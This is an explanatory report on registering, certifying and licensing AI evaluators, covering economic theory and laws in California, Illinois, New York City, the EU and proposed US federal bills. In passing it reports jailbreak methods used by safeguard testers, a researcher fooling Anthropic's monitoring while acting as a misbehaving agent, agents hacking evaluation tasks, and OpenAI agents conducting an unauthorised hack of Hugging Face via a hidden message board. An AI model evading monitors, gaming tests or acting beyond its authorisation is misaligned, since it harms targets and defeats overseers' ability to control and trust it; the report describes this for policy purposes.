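# Registration, certification or licensure for people who evaluate AI systems

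## What do the three tiers mean, and who evaluates AI systems?

AI evaluators test, audit or otherwise assess AI systems and the safeguards developers build around them. One evaluator may check whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, while another may test whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. For most of the field's short history, anyone could do this work. Governments have begun to set rules for entering the field, as they did long ago for doctors, accountants and barbers. They can keep a list of evaluators (registration), vouch for those who meet a standard (certification), or forbid anyone without a permit from doing the work (licensure).

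Almost everything economists know about these three tiers comes from older occupations. Whether it applies to AI evaluators depends on what the tiers require and what evaluators do.

### The three tiers

The standard definitions come from the economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, whose chapter on occupational licensure separated three levels of control.

Under registration, people who do a certain kind of work must put their names on an official list. They may have to pay a fee, but the authority cannot turn away anyone who is willing to sign, so being on the list does not show that a person is good at the work. Friedman gave the example of taxi drivers. If a passenger is robbed by a driver at night and remembers the number displayed in the cab, the police can use it to find the driver.

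Certification adds a judgement of skill. An authority attests that someone has met a standard, but people without the certificate may still do the same work. When Friedman wrote, anyone in most American states could practise as an accountant, but only those who had passed a particular examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Friedman doubted that governments needed to provide even certification, because universities, testing laboratories and department stores already vouched for people and products privately.

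Under licensure, a practitioner must show competence and obtain a permit, and anyone who practises without one risks a fine or jail. Friedman used physicians as his example, but barbers are a more everyday one. A would-be barber in New York State needs 53 days of training and must then pass a test, according to the Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022), an updated summary of Friedman's chapter.

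Friedman expected registration to lead to certification, and certification to licensure. He thought practitioners would press for each step because they care about the rules of their trade far more than their scattered customers do. States were already reserving a growing range of tasks to certified public accountants, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence. He did think certification limits what practitioners can charge, since customers can go to uncertified ones if the certified ones charge too much. Friedman opposed licensing even for doctors, so his forecast partly reflects his advocacy, but his definitions of the tiers don't depend on the forecast.

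A scheme's name is a poor guide to its tier. A "registered" nurse, for example, needs a licence. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists registered nurses as the largest of the main licensed trades in Illinois in 1958, at approximately 60,500, using figures from the state's Department of Registration and Education. It is safer to ignore the name and ask whether people without the credential may do the work, and whether anyone has tested the skill of those who hold it.

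| Scheme | May others do the work? | Has anyone tested skill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary register | Yes | No | A trade directory |
| Mandatory register | No | No | Taxi drivers |
| Certification | Yes | Yes | Certified public accountants |
| Licensure | No | Yes | Barbers, physicians, registered nurses |

A mandatory register therefore doesn't fit neatly into one tier. Like a licence, it bars unlisted people from practising, but being listed is not evidence of ability. If the authority can remove people who do bad work, the register has some of the force of a licence, even without an entrance examination. These points matter when interpreting California's register of AI auditors.

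### People and organisations

Friedman's tiers apply to individuals, but much of the current activity around AI concerns organisations. Recognising that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify is usually called accreditation, though usage is inconsistent here too. SB 813, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026, requires a state agency to "certify" independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would test advanced AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the certificate goes to the organisation, and individual testers do not have to pass anything.

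A personal credential follows its holder to the next job, whereas an organisation can lose its best people and remain accredited, at least for a time. But evaluation often takes a team because no member could do it alone. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, talks of assembling "dream teams" from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm that is paid to break into systems, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. Every member of such a team might fail an examination that covered everything the team knows.

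A state can also combine the two. Friedman noted that almost every American state licensed only doctors who had graduated from approved medical schools, and that the approved list was nearly always the American Medical Association's. He thought approving schools gave the profession more control over entry than licensing individual doctors did.

### Four kinds of evaluator

"AI auditor" and "AI evaluator" cover several jobs. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, found that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Bogen sorts evaluators' work by how broad their questions are and how independent they are of the company whose system they evaluate. Combining these two criteria with who pays the evaluator gives roughly four occupations.

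Legal compliance auditors gather evidence on whether an AI system or its owner meets the requirements of a law. They spend their time requesting records, reading technical documentation and, where the law concerns outcomes, calculating those outcomes. For example, an auditor might compare how often a lending model approves applicants from different groups, or check that a company has the risk management system that the European Union's AI Act requires. The company being audited usually pays. Regulators rely on the result, and so do the people the system scores, though most of them will never see it.

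Auditors of management systems examine the company more than the model. They interview employees and sample paperwork to check whether the company has a procedure for identifying risks, whether a named person is responsible for each risk, and whether staff followed the procedure. They usually compare what they find with a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A company with excellent procedures could pass even if its model is dangerous. The company pays for the audit because it wants the certificate, which its business customers rely on. Brundage told Kahn that insurers and investors may also come to demand audits of AI companies.

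Testers of dangerous capabilities and safeguards work on the models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has described what these testers do for its members. Some re-run a developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, often where a result fell just short of a danger threshold. Others attack the safeguards by spreading a forbidden request over a long conversation until the model's refusals weaken, or by writing a chemical compound in an unusual notation that the filters might miss.

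The best-known organisation of this kind is METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. For a risk assessment published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

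Payment varies more here than among auditors. Some developers hire outside firms to test their models. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models. The public and governments rely on evaluators' results because they cannot see the evidence themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. It named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators.

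Unpaid and academic researchers choose their own questions. They test products that anyone can use and publish the failures they find, which journalists, regulators and other researchers then use. Universities or grants fund some of this work, and the rest is unpaid. These researchers usually have far less access than invited evaluators, but no company can narrow their inquiry or edit their findings. That freedom suits the search for harms nobody had anticipated, and Bogen considers it necessary for revealing some risks.

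People move between these occupations, and one project can mix them, but the differences between them matter for any credential. A compliance auditor answers a narrow question that someone else has written down, so an examiner can define competent work in advance. That is much harder to do for a researcher looking for a harm nobody has described yet.

### What counts as a good evaluation

In a good evaluation, the evaluator finds the system's faults, reports no false ones, and states the evaluation's limits. An evaluator can fail at any one of these without failing at the others.

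Evaluators often miss faults because a test is set at the wrong difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a very hard test while already being capable of serious harm. It also lists a flaw that reviewers look for in a developer's safety case, which is treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none. False alarms can arise when a test of knowledge about pathogens measures ordinary microbiology, which is weak evidence of whether a model could help to build a weapon. They can also arise when a model cheats. METR found that AI agents had hacked the test in some of the long tasks they had apparently completed. An evaluator who accepted those scores without checking would have credited the agents with abilities they had not shown.

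Stating limits means showing readers how much they must take on trust, not just adding a paragraph of caveats. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders struggle to judge such work because they cannot check its reasoning without seeing the main evidence.

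An AI evaluation is harder for a customer to judge than a haircut, because a clean report from a careless evaluator looks just like a clean report on a sound system. A missed fault comes to light only when someone triggers it, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many different adversaries start attacking the system. If a missed fault had a one in twenty chance of surfacing each year, the chance that it was still hidden after five years would be 77 per cent (0.95⁵). By then the developer may have replaced the model and the evaluator may have changed jobs. False alarms are also hard to detect, because if a developer adds safeguards after a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

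### How few evaluators there are

The organisations doing the most demanding work are small. METR listed 25 technical staff on its website in November 2026. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that six METR staff are to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. Placing six people at each of the four companies whose internal models METR examined in the spring would take 24 people, nearly its whole technical staff. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded to develop audit standards, conducts no audits itself. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years.

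A bill in Massachusetts would raise demand for evaluators by requiring yearly compliance audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin reports that there are not enough people with the right skills to staff such a regime. Few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge the work requires, and Kahn notes that the companies under audit often hire away those who do. Evaluation organizations have to compete with those companies on pay. METR, for example, advertised a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* position with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates.

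There is some evidence against a shortage. METR told supporters in its progress report that strong interest from candidates had let it hire excellent researchers, some from top doctoral programmes. But a famous non-profit with generous donors can fill its posts even when the field as a whole is short of people, and a report to supporters is unlikely to mention failed searches. The shortage still looks real, though money and reputation can ease it for a few employers.

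Large investigations also need a lot of computing. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and co-ordinated it on an unauthorised message board. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to find out how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free access to its models. The inquiry used about $400,000 of that access, as Stan reported, which is roughly a year's salary for a senior METR researcher. An evaluator without free access would have had to find the money elsewhere or do a smaller study.

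This work differs from barbering, and from most trades economists have studied, in three ways. The skills are scarce, so any rule that keeps people out shrinks an already very small supply. The skills also change fast. METR used to list discovering new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably do one day, but removed it because they can now do it. Finally, outsiders find it hard to verify the quality of the work, which gives buyers a reason to want a credential but leaves examiners with little to base one on.

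## What does the law require of AI evaluators today?

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell certain AI audits in California will first have to join a public register, which requires paperwork and a fee but no examination. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor of their choice every year from 2028. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the auditors need only be independent. The European Union checks the competence of some assessors before they start work, but few AI systems need their assessment.

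### California's register of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first, Assembly Bill 1405, creates the register of AI auditors and puts California's Government Operations Agency in charge of it. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. An AI auditor is a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", so staff who check their own employer's product presumably don't have to register.

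An earlier draft covered only audits required by state statute, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* analysis. The enacted definition also covers audits of legal compliance that a company commissions voluntarily.

Legal compliance auditors clearly meet the definition. California already requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a firm hired to check a developer's compliance with its framework would be conducting a covered audit. A tester who only measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen probably falls outside the definition, because that test examines the model rather than the company's controls. Testers of safeguards are harder to classify. If a developer's framework promises certain filters, those filters are arguably a system the developer needs for compliance,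 and a firm hired to attack them might have to register. The agency may issue regulations, and this is one of the questions it will probably have to settle.

To register, an auditor files its business name, contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a self-description of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, the most informative item, which must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. Auditors may redact trade secrets, and they have 90 days to report material changes. The agency publishes the filing beside a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. It also issues a registration number, which the auditor must display on its advertising for covered audits.

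A careful buyer could learn something from these filings. An auditor who claims that a test catches 95 per cent of faults would have to explain how it knows, and a rival could object. But the law doesn't require the agency to check the explanation, and it requires no examination, degree or minimum experience of auditors. It also gives the agency no ground for rejecting an applicant who has supplied the information and paid the fee. The fee may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

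The ban on everyone else is nonetheless complete. From 2029 a person may not "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering.

The law is unclear about who must register. It refers to a registered auditor assigning individuals to an audit, which suggests that a firm registers once for all its staff, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person" who conducts an audit. The law also sets no penalty for auditing without registration. Its sanctions apply only to registered auditors, so the state would need to rely on other laws to stop someone who had never registered.

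### What California's registered auditors must do

Under AB 1405, registered auditors must keep their details up to date, follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, and give the auditee a signed and dated report. The report must cover the audit's scope and results, whether the auditee followed its own internal safety standards, and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for deficiencies. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, but the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

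Under the independence rules, an auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The auditee may pay for the audit, because reasonable payment does not by itself count as such an interest. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the same client. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit.

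Auditors may accept a job with a client the day after their work for that client ends. Earlier drafts would have made them wait 12 months, but the legislature removed that requirement. Since AI companies often hire evaluators away, an auditor who hopes for an offer still has a reason to be lenient with a client.

The only rule about skill applies to the team as a whole. A registered auditor must ensure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to perform the audit competently, including any specialised expertise the subject needs. This suits work that takes a team, but the firm decides whether its own team is good enough, and the state would probably investigate only if somebody complained.

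The next clause could change that, because it requires registered auditors to comply with any further professional standards the agency adopts on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence or conduct. If the agency required every audit team to include someone who had passed a particular examination, California would have something close to licensure without another vote in the legislature, since unregistered auditors may not practise and the agency can remove registrants who break the rules. But the standards bind only auditors who have already registered, so unlike an ordinary licensing body, the agency might have to admit an unqualified applicant and then remove it.

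Enforcement starts with reports of misconduct, which anyone can submit through the agency's website. Auditors may not prevent their employees from reporting violations or retaliate against those who do. The agency may investigate a report but doesn't have to. It may remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the auditor to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the removal.

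The law does not provide for routine inspections or set fines. It also does not require the agency to publish misconduct reports, so a buyer might never learn that an auditor had been reported ten times. Complaints are a weak check on this kind of work in any case. The auditor's staff and the auditee are best placed to know that an audit was careless, and an auditee with a clean report has little reason to complain.

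Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but the law treats their reports as adequate if the reports cover the required subjects and the accountants follow their own profession's rules. Those rules include California's Accountancy Act and the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. On similar terms, the law treats accountants as meeting all the independence and competence duties, including the duty to follow any competence standards the agency adds later. If the agency added an AI exam, it could therefore apply to a specialist testing firm but not to an accounting firm that did the same audit.

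The accountants' code requires professional competence, so an accounting firm could not properly accept work beyond its abilities. But if the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must refer the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, whose expertise is in accounting. The board investigates under its own procedures and reports back to the agency.

### California's independent verification organisations

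The second law Newsom signed that day, Senate Bill 813, lets the agency designate auditors as IVOs if it considers them expert. The agency must publish criteria and an application process by 1 January 2028. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant submits its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and whatever documents the agency needs to verify the application.

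The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them, and whether the applicant has engaged people with "sufficient technical expertise". It must also consider how the applicant manages conflicts of interest and whether the applicant is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result, a condition that AB 1405 does not explicitly set for ordinary registrants.

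The agency decides how much expertise is sufficient. BSA, a software trade association, complained in August that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications, and the enacted version still specifies no test, degree or length of experience. The agency will get advice from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies that IVOs may assess will have a say in who qualifies as an IVO.

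Leaving the criteria open lets the agency revise them more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. The agency must review them regularly and update them as technology and best practice change. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentations in an audit report, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding.

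Designation is voluntary. Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a model, and auditors may do the same work without the designation, provided they register when AB 1405 requires it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not settle the case.

Under the original version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. A later draft, described in another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. The legislature removed the commission, the certification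 of models and the presumption. Developers now have less reason to pay for an IVO's assessment, unless customers, insurers or investors ask for one.

The enacted text uses the word "designate", but in terms of the three tiers this is certification, applied to organisations.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit and a signature

Illinois regulates the AI developers being audited more than it regulates their auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models.

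The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first meet that description, whichever is later, they must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the act's central section. That section requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their models. Because this is a compliance audit, a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework might get a clean report.

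The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the models the act covers. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the legislature clarified who could do the audits after the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, objected that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing one.

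The Illinois act limits who can qualify as an auditor, but no official has to approve the auditor a developer chooses. The state doesn't keep a list of auditors or require them to pass an exam. The developer bears the risk of choosing badly, because failing to obtain an audit as the act requires carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The act sets no penalty for the auditor.

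Developers may have few candidates to choose from. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins warns that traditional financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the act requires. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, would count as one.

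The audit report must list everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The signature ties the judgement to a named person, which a company's certificate or a place on a register doesn't necessarily do. But the lead auditor needs no personal qualification, and the act doesn't specify what happens if the certification turns out to be wrong. Any pressure on the lead auditor would come mostly from reputation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and signing a clean report could damage the auditor's reputation if the company later had a disaster.

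Even a highly qualified auditor will depend on the developer's co-operation. The act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require auditors to read those materials on its premises and may restrict their note-taking and copying.

### New York City: five years of law, few audits

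New York City has the longest-running American regime. Its council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools each year for bias by race and sex. They must also post the results on their websites and notify applicants that they use such a tool.

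An auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and are more likely to scrutinise a tool with a lower ratio. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

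For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers soon after the law took effect. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies using identical software could reach different answers. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or have hidden a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply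 to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Not posting could be cheaper, because the fine for breaking the law is at most $547,500 a year on the reading Wright and colleagues used, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

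The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law required auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, and set almost no other requirements for them. Some interviewees based their claim to competence on social statistics, others on software engineering, human resources or occupational psychology. Some believed that an auditor could also advise the client on fixing problems, while others thought this would destroy the auditor's independence. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and described the audit as independent.

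The quality of the work varied too. Auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although this was against the city's rules. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split. Another interviewee pointed out that the rules included so little about sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that made a client look good. Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common these practices were, and people who agree to discuss their methods with researchers may well be more careful than their competitors.

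Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 potential problems among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

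An entry credential would have helped with only part of this. A competence test might have screened out auditors who didn't know the rules on guessing race from names, and a clearer definition of independence would have ruled out the in-house audits. Neither would have produced more audits from employers who had decided the law did not apply to them. Nor would a credential have helped a regulator that found one problem where state auditors found 17. California's agency, like New York's, will investigate after someone complains.

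### The European Union and China

The EU has the strictest entry rule, but it covers only some high-risk AI systems. Under the AI Act, these systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose. Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough permanently available staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and computing, and the act's requirements. It must understand the work well enough to judge what its subcontractors do. It must also be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

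Only an approved "notified body" may carry out these assessments, so the scheme amounts to licensing organisations, but not the people who work for them. Most providers of high-risk systems don't need a notified body. Companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software, for example, assess their own products. Notified bodies are required mainly for biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied the official technical standards, and for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the act's requirements for high-risk systems as predominantly self-regulatory.

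The rules for notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start a year later under the act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to no later than December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users a month in the EU, to undergo an independent audit every year. Article 37 requires the audit organisation to have proven risk management expertise and technical competence, but the platform picks the organisation and no authority approves it beforehand.

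For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the rules on evaluators' competence are mostly in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, skill and experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security. A developer that searches properly and finds nobody suitable may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

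Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The AI Act requires these experts to have particular expertise in AI, be independent of any AI provider and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission decides for each appointment whether an expert meets these requirements, and the appointment does not give the expert a general right to practise.

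China's labour ministry has been adding AI jobs to its national classification of occupations, including one in 2024 for people who build and run generative AI applications. Adding an entry for AI testers would not create a licence, because the classification guides training and skill assessment. A separate national catalogue lists the qualifications people must hold to practise.

The table sorts the American and European regimes by who may do the work and who judges their skill.

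| Regime | Key date | Who may do the work? | Who judges their skill? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Ban on the unregistered from 1 January 2029 | Registered auditors only | The auditor, for its own team | Mandatory registration, with power to add competence standards |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Designated IVOs and other auditors alike | The state agency, when an auditor applies | Certification, of organisations |
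| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Any competent and independent third party | The developer that hires it | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Any independent auditor | The employer, if anyone | None |
| EU notified bodies | Rules in force since 2 August 2025 | Approved bodies only, where the AI Act requires one | A national authority, before work begins | Licensure, of organisations |
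| EU platform audits | In force since 2024 | Any organisation that meets the legal criteria | The platform that hires it | None |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Published July 2025 | Any evaluator that meets the code's criteria | The developer that appoints it | None |

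## Who proposes which credential, and why?

The strongest credential proposed in the United States is a federal licence for organisations that assess the largest AI developers. Two members of Congress proposed it in June 2026, and a bill introduced in July would keep the licence but cover fewer developers. Britain is starting with individuals and working towards a professional certificate. Other proposals would rate auditors, assign them to companies, or grade the audits. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of December, before any of these schemes exists.

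### A federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose the licence in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license IVOs. Developers above roughly the same thresholds as in Illinois would have to hire one within a year of enactment.

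An IVO would check whether the developer had complied with its own published safety framework, as auditors in Illinois will, and would also judge whether the framework was good enough. Under the draft, a framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. An assessor would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and experts in pathogens or computer security are not especially qualified to estimate the benefits.

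An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would check that developers had fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The centre's director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. The draft does not require an examination, a degree or even a list of staff qualifications, although the director could add requirements. A lead partner would sign each report and certify that the IVO had been qualified to do the work.

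The independence rule may be hard to satisfy. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But the developer hires the IVO and presumably pays it, so a successful IVO might earn all its income from the industry it must be independent of. Free access to developers' models, which METR relies on, might also be a problem. The director would have to specify in regulations which of these arrangements are acceptable.

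The rules for keeping a licence are stricter than those for most occupations. The director would have to revoke it if the IVO seriously departed from its plan or lost its independence, if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, or if new technology had made its methods obsolete. The rule on obsolete methods makes sense because the skills of AI evaluation go out of date quickly, and it would do more than a one-time examination to keep methods current. It could also leave a developer without an assessor at short notice, because a new kind of model might make several IVOs' methods obsolete at once.

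In return, a licensed IVO would get broad protection from lawsuits. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could not recover any of it from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

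Some protection from lawsuits can reasonably be defended, because no evaluator the size of METR could pay a billion-dollar judgment and insurers might refuse to cover one. Without protection, the best small organisations might not apply for licences. But the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that could make an evaluator careful about faults that may stay hidden for years. The draft forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines apply to developers, so an IVO that did poor work would mainly risk losing its licence.

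The federal draft would mostly protect assessors from lawsuits, but not the developers they assess. The original version of California's SB 813 would instead have given the legal advantage to developers of certified models.

### What changed in July

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the licence but gives the two jobs to different kinds of evaluator.

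| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues licences? | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire a licensed IVO? | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| Who checks compliance with the framework? | The licensed IVO | Any competent and independent third party |
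| When must developers first hire an IVO? | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence going to an IVO that has room for a client |
| Must applicants describe their staff's technical qualifications? | No | Yes, and those of subcontractors |
| What if an assessed model proves unsafe? | The IVO loses its licence | The IVO keeps its licence if it gave adequate warning and the developer ignored it |
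| Protection from lawsuits | Yes | Yes |

The annual compliance audit would apply to a wider group of developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Its rules on who may audit closely follow Illinois's, and no official approves the choice of auditor.

The bill requires a licence for the work whose quality is harder to define. The sponsors seem to have chosen that work because mistakes in it would do the most harm. That choice is defensible, but it gives the official issuing licences less basis for deciding who qualifies.

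The FRONTIER Act would also make an IVO's mistakes more serious. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. People could die if an IVO missed a fault, and a false alarm could take a safe product off the market for weeks. IVOs would send reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer could not keep a bad result to itself as some employers in New York did.

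Small specialist groups could take part without running a whole assessment, because an IVO may subcontract parts of the work to a specialist organisation as long as the IVO remains responsible for the result. The subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality, but apparently does not need its own licence. For example, a biosecurity group of ten people could test a model's knowledge of pathogens while a larger firm handled the rest. This is close to the mixed teams Brundage has in mind.

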